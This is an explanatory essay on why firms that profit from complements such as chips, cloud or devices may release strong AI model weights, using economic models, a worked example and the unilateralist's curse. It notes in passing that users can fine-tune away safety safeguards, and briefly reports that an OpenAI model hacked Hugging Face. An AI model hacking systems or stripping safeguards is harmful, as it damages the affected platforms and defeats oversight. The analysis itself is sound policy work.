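# How profits from complementary products drive the open release of strong AI models

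## What does it mean to earn money from a complement to AI models?

Companies that build large AI models can sell access to them or publish them for anyone to download. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks. But some firms earn most of their money from complements, which are products that people use together with AI models, such as chips, cloud computing, devices, advertising or applications. Such a firm can gain when strong models are cheap, whoever makes them. It then has a commercial reason to publish a strong model, even if its rivals think publication unsafe. Because nobody can recall a published model, one firm could make a strong model permanently available even if all the others withheld theirs.

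### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, and fine-tune it, which means altering it by training it further on new examples. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through servers that the developer or a partner runs.

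Both closed and open models vary in how much the developer shares. Some closed models never leave the company. Others are available through a chat application or an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model through that interface without giving them the weights. Developers of open models may publish the weights alone or add the training data and code. Most models that people call "open source" include only the weights. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came without training code and with a restrictive license. The economics depend on whether customers can download the weights, because a customer who has them no longer needs the developer's servers.

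It also makes publication permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as one-directional, since a firm can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it somewhere else. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it. Users can also fine-tune away the safeguards that make an open-weight model refuse harmful requests.

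Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell also signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue that the benefits, including better tools for defenders, justify release.

### Spolsky's rule

Two products are complements when people usually buy or use them together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. When flights to Miami get cheaper, demand for hotel rooms there rises. When computers get cheaper, people buy more of them, and each one needs an operating system. Both examples come from the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), which draws a rule of strategy from them: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditize a product is to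 make it so widely available that competition drives its price towards the cost of supplying it.

Suppose a business would pay up to ten cents to have an AI model do some task, and now pays six cents to the model's owner and three cents for the computing. If competition brings the model's price to zero, the seller of computing gains in two ways. It sells more computing, because tasks worth only four or five cents to a customer are now worth doing. It can also charge more than three cents for the computing on the ten-cent task without losing the sale, provided that it does not face the same competition.

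Spolsky's best historical example is the IBM PC. IBM published the computer's technical details so that other manufacturers could make memory cards, disk drives and printers for it. As they did, add-ins became cheap and demand for PCs rose. But Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, had deliberately avoided giving IBM an exclusive license, and it sold the same system to firms that cloned IBM's machine. This made the PC itself a commodity with thin margins, as the add-ins had become, and Microsoft kept the profit.

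Spolsky chose these examples to illustrate a theory he already had, so they are limited evidence for it. He explains Netscape's decision to publish the code of its web browser as an attempt to commoditize browsers and sell servers, but admits that a likelier explanation is that management did not know what it was doing. He also describes Sun Microsystems, a hardware maker, acting against its own interest by promoting software that made hardware interchangeable. So firms sometimes ignore the incentive, and observers can sometimes mistake it for the reason behind a decision that had other causes.

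He adds a warning that matters more for AI. He thought that software easily commoditizes hardware, but that hardware makers find it very hard to commoditize software, because switching even to a free program takes users time and trouble. Sources disagree about whether AI models resemble office software in this respect. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026), an investor-style memo, puts switching costs between models at effectively zero, since routing tools let a developer send each request to whichever model is cheapest. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that a company that builds on one family of models learns its strengths and failures, and loses part of that knowledge when it moves to another. If that is right, a free model pushes down its rivals' prices less than its own price would suggest.

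### A contest between layers

Gwern's essay *Laws of Tech* restates Spolsky's rule as a contest over who gets paid. A smartphone needs a radio, an operating system, and applications worth running. Since each layer is necessary but none is sufficient, the product itself doesn't determine how its makers should divide what the customer pays. In practice, the money goes to whichever layer lacks competition. A firm that dominates one layer therefore wants enough competition in the layers above and below to prevent a second monopolist from emerging there and raising prices. Releasing some intellectual property is often cheaper than buying or building those layers, which takes a great deal of capital and may attract antitrust regulators.

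Gwern's account adds a defensive motive to Spolsky's, in which a firm wants to sell more of its own product. Gwern's firm also fears that a supplier could squeeze its profits. That fear alone may lead a firm to pay to keep a neighboring layer competitive, even when it expects no extra sales from doing so.

The layers around an AI model are easy enough to name. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, counts power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, a scheme that comes up in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Devices and advertising belong on the list too. Cheap models could raise profits in each of the businesses that matter here:

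- Chips: every use of a model takes computation, and clients who spend less on software have more left for hardware, as the analyst Bill Wong put it in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Makes Its Latest Show of Support for Open Source AI*.
- Cloud computing: a customer with free weights still has to run them somewhere, and Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models, charges for hosting them, as Xu and colleagues note.
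- Devices: a laptop or phone that can run a free model locally gives its owner a service with no fee per use, which makes the device worth more.
- Applications: a company that sells, say, a coding assistant buys model use as an input, so a cheaper model widens its margin or lets it cut prices and win customers.
- Advertising: a firm that sells advertisements around free services can improve those services at less cost, and need not pay a toll to whoever controls the best model.

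"Free AI should be great for chips," Huang said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), and great for data centers as well. His statement is better evidence of how he wants others to see Nvidia's interest than of whether he is right about it. He was speaking after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, a cheap model close to the frontier (the most capable models in existence). Investors had responded by selling Nvidia's shares, fearing that cheaper, more efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centers. Either view can be right, depending on why the model is cheap. If its owner takes no margin, the chip maker gains. If it needs less computing, the chip maker gains only when the growth in use outweighs the drop in computing per use.

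Nvidia's position can also be read as defensive. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) suggests that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips. He also says that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. Almost everyone who testifies on this subject has a financial interest in it.

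Advertising is the least secure complement on the list. Gwern writes that for Google, AI is "a complement right up until it's a substitute". A model can help Google sell search ads by improving search results, but if it answers the question itself, it replaces the page where those ads appear.

### The argument in five premises

No single writer makes the full argument. Spolsky and Gwern supply the business logic, which economists have since applied to AI. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Leisten with a model in which publishing pays when complementary services, such as hosting, are profitable enough. Writers on AI safety add that release is permanent and that responsibility for harm is unclear. Gee comes closest to combining these ideas. He argues that firms with a strong position in one layer pay for open models in another, which he calls "layer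 defense", and that open models will spread whatever the closed laboratories do. But he writes about markets and does not ask who bears the harm. His forecast also rests on the low cost of distributed development and the demand for cheap models, and he calls layer defense the most contingent of the three forces.

Put together, the argument needs five premises. All but the last must hold for the same firm at the same time.

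1. Some firm that is able to build a strong model earns mainly from a complement. The test is to look at the firms that can train models near the frontier and ask where their profit comes from. Plenty of companies would like cheap models and cannot make one, though they can pay someone else to: Gwern notes that CoreWeave, which rents out computing, was an early funder of an effort to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3.

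2. Cheap strong models raise that firm's profit. Here one has to ask whether sales of the complement really grow when models get cheaper, and whether the firm keeps the gain or loses it to competitors in its own layer. Google's search business shows how the sign could flip as models improve.

3. Publishing weights is a paying way to make strong models cheap. It is possible to want cheap models and still prefer that somebody else give them away. The question is whether release earns the firm more than keeping the weights and selling access would. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, finds that firms are likeliest to publish when they own a significant but not excessive share of the compatible applications. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and explain the rest by what owners learn from outside developers and build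 into their next model. They did not observe that long-run value directly. They inferred it from the assumption that firms choose rationally, so the missing half could also contain other motives, later sales of complements among them.

4. The firm bears little of any harm that its release does to others. Economists call such a cost an externality. What needs checking is whether courts, regulators, customers or the firm's own reputation can send the bill back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear who should answer for harm when someone has modified an open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can no longer see misuse or trace it to a source. With a closed model there is at least an address: when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, as Artzi observes, Hugging Face had a company to turn to. The harm in question is the marginal risk, meaning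 what a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If that is nil, firms may still publish for profit, but nobody has much reason to mind.

5. One release is enough for everyone. This depends on whether people who could not build a model can actually use one that somebody else has published. Copying is trivial. Running is less so, since the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The premise can also change what other firms think their own caution achieves. In the Axios interview Huang urged Anthropic to offer everyone its restricted cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos, as a service, on the ground that "open models are available anyhow". That follows only if the open models can do what Mythos does.

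## When does it pay a firm to give a strong model away?

A firm that would profit from cheap strong models still has to decide whether to supply one itself. This involves two decisions: whether to publish a model it has already trained, and whether to train one in order to publish it. The cost of training matters only to the second decision, because a firm with a finished model has already spent that money.

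### The release condition

Publishing a finished model pays when

sΔV > R + L + λH

The left side is the firm's gain. ΔV is the extra profit that all sellers of a complement together earn from the release, compared with what they would earn if customers used the best model already open. The firm has a share s of that complement's market, so it collects sΔV. The right side is the sum of the firm's costs. R is the revenue the firm loses because customers stop paying it for access to models. L is the cost of helping rivals, who can learn from the model or build it into competing products. H is the expected harm the release does to other people, and λ is the share of that harm the firm pays for.

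If the firm has not trained the model yet, the training cost C joins the right side:

sΔV > R + L + λH + C

Firms rarely publish their estimates of these quantities, but there is some evidence about how large each one might be.

R is often smaller than the firm's whole revenue from its models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a Banca d'Italia paper (Taboga 2026), argues that customers buy a service of which the weights are only one input. The service also includes the software around the model, connections to tools and search, enough computing to answer quickly, and a contract with somebody who is liable if it fails. Publishing the weights transfers none of these. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Still, other companies can host a published model and undercut the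 firm on price. R is likely to be large if the firm's customers care mainly about the model, and small if they want the rest of the service too.

Xu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built one of its own published models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. This is a concrete example of L, because Alibaba had paid to train that base model and a competitor could start from it for free.

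The condition also treats s as the firm's share of the gain, which assumes that new business divides in the same proportions as existing business. A firm that hosts its own model may get a larger share if customers expect the developer to run it best. ΔV shrinks over time because it is measured against the best model already open, so the firm collects its gain only until someone else releases a model as good.

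The harm term includes the externality from the fourth premise in the calculation. The firm counts the harm, H, only as λH, and liability law is one of the things that can change λ.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a release would add $5bn to a firm's profits in the complement market, but the firm would lose $0.5bn in model revenue and $0.3bn by helping rivals. Training the model costs $1bn, and the firm expects to pay for none of the harm, so λH is zero.

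| Case | Firm's gain on the complement (sΔV) | Net gain from publishing a finished model | Net gain after paying for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with 40% of the complement market | $2.0bn | $1.2bn | $0.2bn |
| Firm with 20% of the complement market | $1.0bn | $0.2bn | −$0.8bn |
| Firm with 40%, after a rival has published a good model | $0.4bn | $0.2bn | −$0.8bn |

In the last row, the rival's model has cut ΔV to $1bn, because customers already have something nearly as good for free. R and L also fall to $0.1bn each, because customers were already leaving and competitors already had a free model to learn from.

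With the original numbers, a firm needs 16% of the complement market to profit from publishing a finished model, and 36% to profit from training one for release. After the rival's release, the share needed rises only to 20% for publishing but to 120% for training, so even a firm that owned the entire complement market would not train another model to give away. A firm that already had a finished model might well publish it.

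A firm can therefore want cheap models without being willing to pay for one. Every firm in the example gains when a strong model becomes free, but only the 40% firm gains enough to pay for the model itself, and only if no rival has published first.

The example uses the same R in both decisions, which suits a firm that already sells access to an older model and would lose those customers by giving a new one away. A firm with no model business loses no revenue when it trains a model to give away, so the condition for training is too strict for it. However, setting R to zero in the last column doesn't change any of the three signs.

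The training cost matters more. The Stanford AI Index, which Taboga cites, put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at about $170m. If C were that low, both losses in the last column would become gains of about $0.03bn. DeepSeek reported far less, roughly $5.6m for its base model and $294,000 for the reinforcement-learning stage that produced R1. Those figures leave out earlier research and experiments, and other analysts have doubted them. The computing for one successful run is also only part of a model's cost. But if training gets cheap enough, the two decisions become almost the same, and firms with small shares of a complement market can afford to train models for release.

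Some firms will also have covered C before they consider publishing. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in 2023 that the company would build generative AI "into every single one of our products", as quoted in *Open Sourcing GPTs*. If a firm trains a strong model because its own products need one, it only has to meet the condition for publishing. The condition for training applies in full to a firm that has little use for the model itself, such as a chip maker that wants its customers to have one.

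Each dollar of harm that a firm expects to pay for reduces its net gain from a release by a dollar. In the example, the 20% firm would not publish a finished model if it expected to pay for more than $0.2bn of harm, and the 40% firm would not if it expected to pay for more than $1.2bn. Making firms pay for harm is therefore least likely to deter those that gain most from a release.

### Letting another firm pay

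When the 20% firm publishes, its competitors in the complement market collect the other $4bn and pay nothing. Economists call this free-riding. Imagine five such firms that split the market equally. Together they would gain $5bn from a free model that costs $1.8bn in training, lost revenue and help to rivals. Yet each of them would lose $0.8bn by supplying it alone, so each would rather that one of the others did. (What happens when several firms could each release a model, and each knows it, depends on more than this sum.)

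Firms could also share the cost of an open model. Gambardella and von Hippel, in a 2018 paper that *Open Sourcing GPTs* reviews, describe firms that buy the same input and collaborate on an open version of it to bypass their supplier. Sharing makes the cost worthwhile for each firm, but competitors then have to agree on who pays what.

Free-riding happened in software. Taboga recalls that Amazon Web Services built a business around open software it did not own, and that Microsoft moved from open hostility towards Linux to supporting it on its own cloud. As in Gwern's account, the owner of a bottleneck gains when the neighboring layers become cheap, no matter who made them cheap.

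It is harder to tell whether the same holds for AI models. Taboga compares share prices around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. If complement owners gain from other firms' open models, their shares should do better than the market when one appears. In the days when investors reacted to R1, the Nasdaq 100 index fell by 3.0%, while Amazon rose by 0.2%, Meta by 1.9% and Alibaba by 2.9%, which fits this prediction. But Nvidia, which sells the most obvious complement, fell by 17.0%, because R1 came with claims of very cheap training and investors expected developers to need fewer chips.

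The reaction to Kimi K3 fits less well. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that sell models and have little other business, lost the most, at 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which own clouds, applications and large customer bases, lost about 1% each, and the device maker Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Yet Meta fell by 5.2% and Alphabet by 6.5%, both worse than the Nasdaq's 3.1%. One possible reason is that K3 wasn't cheap, and a release that barely lowers prices gives complement owners little to gain. Moonshot charged $3 for a million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $15 for a million output tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's best model at the time. DeepSeek had charged less than a twentieth of the price of OpenAI's comparable model.

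Taboga does not attribute any of these movements to the releases. Both releases came during an earnings season, and the July window also included a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. The figures support the modest claim that owning complements protects a firm when someone else publishes a strong model. They are much weaker evidence that the firm benefits.

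Sales are a more direct measure than share prices, and they look better for the complement owners. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44bn in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82bn in the same quarter a year later, although Nvidia had not paid for DeepSeek's models or most of the other open models released in between. Over eighteen months, weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, grew from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens. Taboga interprets this as efficiency raising total use. Many other things drove demand for AI in that period, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from free weights.

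A firm may benefit from a free model without using it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the costs of running AI systems, describes how an open release can push down the prices of closed models even if nobody switches to the open one. A customer who could credibly switch can bargain for a better deal on the closed model. The survey bases this on bargaining theory and does not test it against price data. If the survey is right, a company that sells applications built on a closed model can pay less for that model because DeepSeek releases its own openly.

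All of this makes waiting attractive, but a rival's model isn't always a perfect substitute. Its license may forbid some uses, or it may run best on another company's chips. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) calls the commercial motive for open releases "strategic market openness" and links openness to intense competition for technological leadership. A firm seeking that leadership wants developers to build on its own model, and a competitor's free model would not achieve that.

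### Gaining from outside improvements

Economists explained why firms give software away long before anyone released a language model. According to the review in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, the main explanation in this research, starting with Lerner and Tirole's work in 2002, is that free software attracts users to complementary products that the firm still sells. Other explanations are that firms want to set a standard, show off technical skill, or learn from the people who use and correct the code.

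This motive fits a chip maker better than a company that uses AI inside its own applications. Such a company can already use a model it has trained at cost, so publishing the model does not make it cheaper for the company. Any gain would have to come from something else, such as weakening a supplier or a rival.

In Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs*, that gain comes from the work outsiders do on an open model. In the theory, a range of software producers can all use language models, though some benefit more than others. One large technology firm owns a share m of these producers, the ones best suited to the technology. Every producer chooses a model and decides how much computing to use to fit it into its product. That computing also improves the model for the next period. A lower-quality open model is already available for free.

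The firm holds a better model of quality q. It can publish the model, which it cannot undo, or keep it closed for another period and charge outsiders a fee. If it publishes, the model is worth

V_open(q) = Π(q, K) + β · V_open(q + ψK + φK_out)

Here Π is the firm's profit from its own applications this period, after it spends K on computing. The rest is the value of having a better model next period, multiplied by β because money is worth less later. The model improves at a rate ψ through the firm's own computing and at a rate φ through outside producers' total computing, K_out. The firm chooses K to maximize the total.

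If the firm keeps the model closed, it is worth

V_closed(q, q_B) = Π(q, K) + F + β · max{V_open(q′), V_closed(q′, q_B′)}

F, the fee income from outsiders, depends on how far q exceeds q_B, the quality of the free alternative. Next period the firm can choose again between publishing and staying closed, so the last term is the larger of the two values. By then, only the firm's own work has improved its model (q′ = q + ψK), and the producers who refused to pay have improved the free alternative (q_B′ = q_B + φK_B).

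The firm publishes its model when V_open exceeds the value of keeping the model closed. If the model is barely better than the free one, outsiders would pay almost nothing for the advantage, so the firm gives up little by publishing and gains their help. If its lead is large, it can charge high fees, which it would lose by publishing. Habibi proves that if the two values are equal at some quality q*, the firm publishes below q* and keeps the model closed above it. A larger lead raises both the gain from publishing and the revenue lost, but past some point the lost revenue grows faster.

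The width of the range in which the firm publishes depends on φ, the usefulness of outside work. If φ is small enough, the range disappears and the firm keeps its model closed however slight its lead. Habibi also shows that a firm that stays closed and does not plan to publish next period charges less than the fee that would earn it the most today, because a higher fee would drive some customers to the free model, where their work would strengthen a competitor. A firm with a small lead would like the open community to be productive, but one with a large lead would gain by slowing it down, for instance by lobbying for restrictions.

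A firm's incentive to publish its model first rises and then falls as its share of applications grows. A firm with very few applications gains little from a better model in its own products, so it prefers to sell access. With a larger share, it gains more from faster improvement, and publishing becomes more attractive. But once it owns most of the applications, few outsiders are left to improve the model for it. Habibi found this pattern by solving his economic model numerically, using parameters he says nobody should take literally. The result doesn't give an estimate of the share at which the incentive peaks.

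He tries to place real firms on the curve by taking the technical categories that appear in language-generation patent applications from 2019 to 2023 and calculating the share each company covers. IBM covers 25%, Google 13%, Microsoft 12% and Meta 11%. If those shares are a fair guide, even very large companies own a modest part of the uses of language models and have plenty to gain from outsiders. But patent categories are a rough stand-in for profitable applications, because a company could cover a tenth of the categories and earn half of the money.

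In the release condition, a larger share s always raises the gain, so the condition does not imply the inverted U. The results differ because s and m measure different things. A dominant chip maker sells to outsiders, who can afford more chips when their models are cheaper, so its dominance strengthens the incentive to release. A dominant application company would release its model to get help from outsiders, but there are hardly any left to help. Firms with complements therefore cannot be treated as one group. At high market shares, the incentive to release should be strongest for sellers of chips or computing and weak for companies that use the model themselves.

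Habibi's account of training is consistent with the worked example. He assumes that a new model costs more to develop when the best open model is better, because the newcomer has to start from a higher standard. Early on, both small and large firms find development worthwhile, but once a good open model exists, only the larger firms do.

### What the evidence from past releases shows

The theory depends on outsiders doing useful work on open models, and Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* tests part of this. In February 2023 Meta made its first LLaMA model available to researchers. Habibi compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI, excluding Meta employees, by their weekly contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers' activity dipped in the first week, probably because they were trying the model out, then rose by 40%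 to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

This was a busy time in AI, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later. When Habibi stopped the count just before GPT-4, the rise was smaller, at 34% to 62%, but still clear. He does not claim that LLaMA caused the increase, because he had no data on who used it and the researchers' activity was already rising somewhat before the release. He also measured only activity, and more contributions to language-model projects need not improve LLaMA or produce anything Meta could use. Jamison and Yu's estimate, in which learning from outsiders makes up for the costs of openness, depends on this link between outside activity and gains to the firm, which Habibi's result does not show.

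Outsiders do a lot of work on open models. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. How much of that work ends up in Alibaba's products is unknown.

In his other test, Habibi took 86 models with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test marked out of 100, and estimated how the chance that a developer released a model openly varied with the model's lead over the best open model at the time. A 10-point lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Once he allowed for the lead, the model's absolute quality made almost no difference. So developers were withholding models that were better than what people could already get for free, rather than simply withholding good ones, as the theory predicts.

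With the lead held equal, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers. For-profit developers were about 18 points less likely to publish than non-profit ones, so the three companies were about as open as universities and non-profit laboratories. Habibi takes this as support for his theory, since these companies have more applications that stand to benefit.

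This is weak support. The standard error on the 21 points is over 9, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to nearly 40 points. Habibi's paper is dated two days after DeepSeek published R1, so its data are too old to cover the wave of Chinese releases that followed. The paper also relies on a single benchmark that many models lack scores for, and whether a developer reports a score may depend on how good the model is. Above all, these are correlations. Google, Meta and Microsoft also differ from other companies in wealth, research culture and legal resources, and a single variable for all three cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of what they sell.

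The dataset is missing some of the firms that matter most here. It has no models from any other large technology company, so the regression cannot show whether chip makers behave as the complement argument predicts. Habibi also acknowledges that he left out how competition between developers affects their decisions to publish. The firm he analyzes faces a free model that improves by itself, but no rivals deciding whether to release their own.

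### When openness helps customers leave

Xu and colleagues reintroduce a competitor. Their two-period economic model deals with switching costs, and it also offers a theory of when a developer should be open at all. In the first period, a developer sells access to its AI model to one application company, which spends effort adapting it for users. In the second, an entrant offers a competing AI model at a low fee, and the application company can switch.

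The developer sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, written η. Openness covers everything that makes the model easier to adapt, including published weights, documentation, tools and license terms. More openness encourages the application company to invest in the developer's model now, but public tools and code also make it easier to adapt the entrant's model later. The company's experience with the developer's model discourages switching, because that experience would lose its value.

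The company stays if its experience is worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the entrant. Formally, it stays when kQ ≥ η, where Q is the effort it put into the application in the first period and k is how much each unit of that effort lowers its later costs. This leaves the developer with three sensible strategies:

- Harvest: be fully open, charge the high fee, and let the customer go in the second period.
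- Defend: charge the high fee but restrict openness enough to keep the customer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it, and then afford to be fairly open without losing the customer.

As k rises, the best strategy can move from Harvest to Defend to Dominate, and openness falls and then rises again. In one of the paper's illustrations, where openness runs from 0 to 1.5, putting different values of k into the formulas gives an openness of 1.5 at k = 0.1, 0.33 at k = 0.2, and 1.29 at k = 0.25. So two developers may be equally open for opposite reasons, one because it expects to lose its customers anyway and the other because it is confident of keeping them.

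L was a fixed sum in the worked example, but here it depends on how firmly customers are attached to the developer, which the developer can change through its fee. A firm whose customers have built years of work around its model takes less risk in publishing it than a newcomer with the same model and no such customers.

In a version of the economic model where the developer owns the application company outright, the developer always chooses full openness, because its own division has to stay with its AI model whatever a rival offers. This result is weaker support than it seems for the idea that firms with their own applications will publish, because a company can give its division the weights without releasing them publicly. Publishing helps only to the extent that outsiders produce tools or improvements that the division can use, which is Habibi's channel again.

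The theory omits several things that matter for open weights. In it, the application company always pays the developer for access and never downloads the weights to run them itself, and no other host sells the same model for less. These assumptions understate R for a firm that actually publishes its weights. Xu and colleagues also leave out any other income the developer might have, including the profit on complements, ΔV, so their developer is open only when that helps it sell access.

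Their baseline also assumes that the entrant will enter the market whatever the developer does. In an extension, the entrant decides whether to pay a cost to enter, and the developer's openness can determine whether a competitor appears. That gives a company that relies on access fees a serious reason to stay closed. For a chip maker, though, a new model developer is one more customer, so the help to rivals that counts as a cost in the release condition could count as a gain.

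## Is one willing firm enough to make a capability public?

A capability becomes public when the first firm releases a model that has it, so availability depends on the least restrained of the firms able to build it. If nine of ten firms keep a dangerous capability private and the tenth publishes the weights of a model that has it, anyone can download that model, and the public is about as exposed as if all ten had published. By contrast, a river gets much cleaner if nine of the ten factories on it stop dumping waste into the water.

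On 1 November 2026, for example, the French developer Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, the model scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and fix software vulnerabilities, and came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in blind coding tests. Mistral says Large 4 refuses harmful requests more often than any other open model, but warns that the safeguards on its own servers don't carry over to copies that other people host. If a competitor had withheld a similar model out of caution, withholding it would no longer keep that level of skill from anyone with the means to run Large 4.

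### Ten firms with a 10% chance each

Suppose that n firms could each publish a model with some capability, and that each has a probability p of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten firms decide independently and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. But if all ten make the same decision, perhaps because they trust the same test results or answer to the same regulator, the chance is only 10%. For real firms, it is somewhere in between, since they read the same research but sell different products under different laws.

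| How the ten firms decide | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Independently, 10% each | 65% |
| Independently, 5% each | 40% |
| Five never publish, the other five decide independently at 10% each | 41% |
| All alike, 10% | 10% |
| Nine never publish, one certainly will | 100% |

In three of these cases, the average chance of publishing is the same, 10% per firm, but the results are very different. The industry's average caution is therefore a poor guide to whether a capability will stay private. Persuading half the firms never to publish also reduces the chance that at least one firm will publish by less than one might hope. If the firms decide independently, each firm's own chance would have to fall to about 1% to bring that overall chance down to 10%.

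The risk of a release grows over time, because a firm that withholds a model this year can still publish it next year. If each of the ten firms had an independent 10% chance of releasing its model in each of three years, the chance of at least one release would be 96%.

### The unilateralist's curse

A firm might publish a dangerous model because it honestly misjudges the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes groups in which such misjudgment is the only problem. Any member of the group can take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, V*, so each member acts if their own estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, is positive.

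If V* is negative, acting is a mistake. The chance that any one member makes it is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of N members makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as before. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1. A single member then acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four members the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

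The group goes wrong even though nobody in it is selfish or makes biased estimates, because its behavior follows its highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who in 1859 imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The example applies to model weights, which are also easy to multiply and hard to recall.

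The same arithmetic helps when the action is good. Some members may be too cautious, but probably not all of them, so somebody acts. A supporter of open weights can accept this analysis and see one willing firm as protection against nine overly cautious ones. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often been right, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

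They suggest several remedies. Members can share their evidence and reasoning, or hold a vote and accept the result. Even without communicating, each member can ask what it would believe if it were the most optimistic in the group, since its decision to act only makes a difference if nobody else would act. In one of their examples, a member acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate, but the estimate should be at least 0.54 in a group of two and at least 1 in a group of four. The curse mainly affects agents who act on their own estimate without making this adjustment, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore calls it a mistake to think that it applies to all agents.

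This partly fits AI developers, who disagree about the marginal risk of a release and whose tests leave plenty of room for error. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that a developer that wants to hold back needs more confidence in its evaluations than existing methods can give. If low confidence keeps developers from holding back, sharing test results should help.

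But firms also differ in what they gain from a release, and sharing test results doesn't change that. The 40% firm in the earlier worked example gains $1.2bn by publishing a finished model, before it pays for any harm. If it had to pay for a tenth of the harm, it would publish whenever it expected total harm of less than $12bn. Suppose it first expects $1bn of harm, and its rivals then convince it to expect $9bn. The firms now agree about the risk, but this one still publishes, because the amount it expects to pay has risen only from $0.1bn to $0.9bn. If it expected to pay nothing, its managers would have reason to consider the rivals' evidence only if they cared about the harm for its own sake.

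Voting has the same weakness. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The four might fairly exclude it from the vote, but that wouldn't stop the project. Deferring to national law can fail for a similar reason, because the country with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

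The curse takes its name from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Bidders have a reason to correct for this, because they bear the loss themselves. A firm that underestimates the harm of a release has much less reason to, because most of the harm falls on other people. But the firm does bear the loss if it overestimates its own profit. Even so, the first firm to publish may be one that has overestimated the value of its complement, and some releases will happen even though they are unprofitable.

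### Do more complement firms mean more releases?

If each firm's chance of publishing stays at 10%, adding firms makes a release more likely. The chance that at least one firm publishes is 41% with five firms and 88% with twenty. The number of developers seems to be growing. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of organizations creating open-weight models has grown faster than the number creating closed ones. Amazon, which owns a large cloud business, has since introduced its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).

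However, p may fall as n rises, because firms can free-ride on each other's releases. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game with this structure. Each of N players can pay a cost K to provide something worth U to every player, where U is larger than K. One volunteer is enough, and any others waste their money. A player who volunteers always gets U − K. A player who waits gets U if somebody else volunteers, and nothing otherwise.

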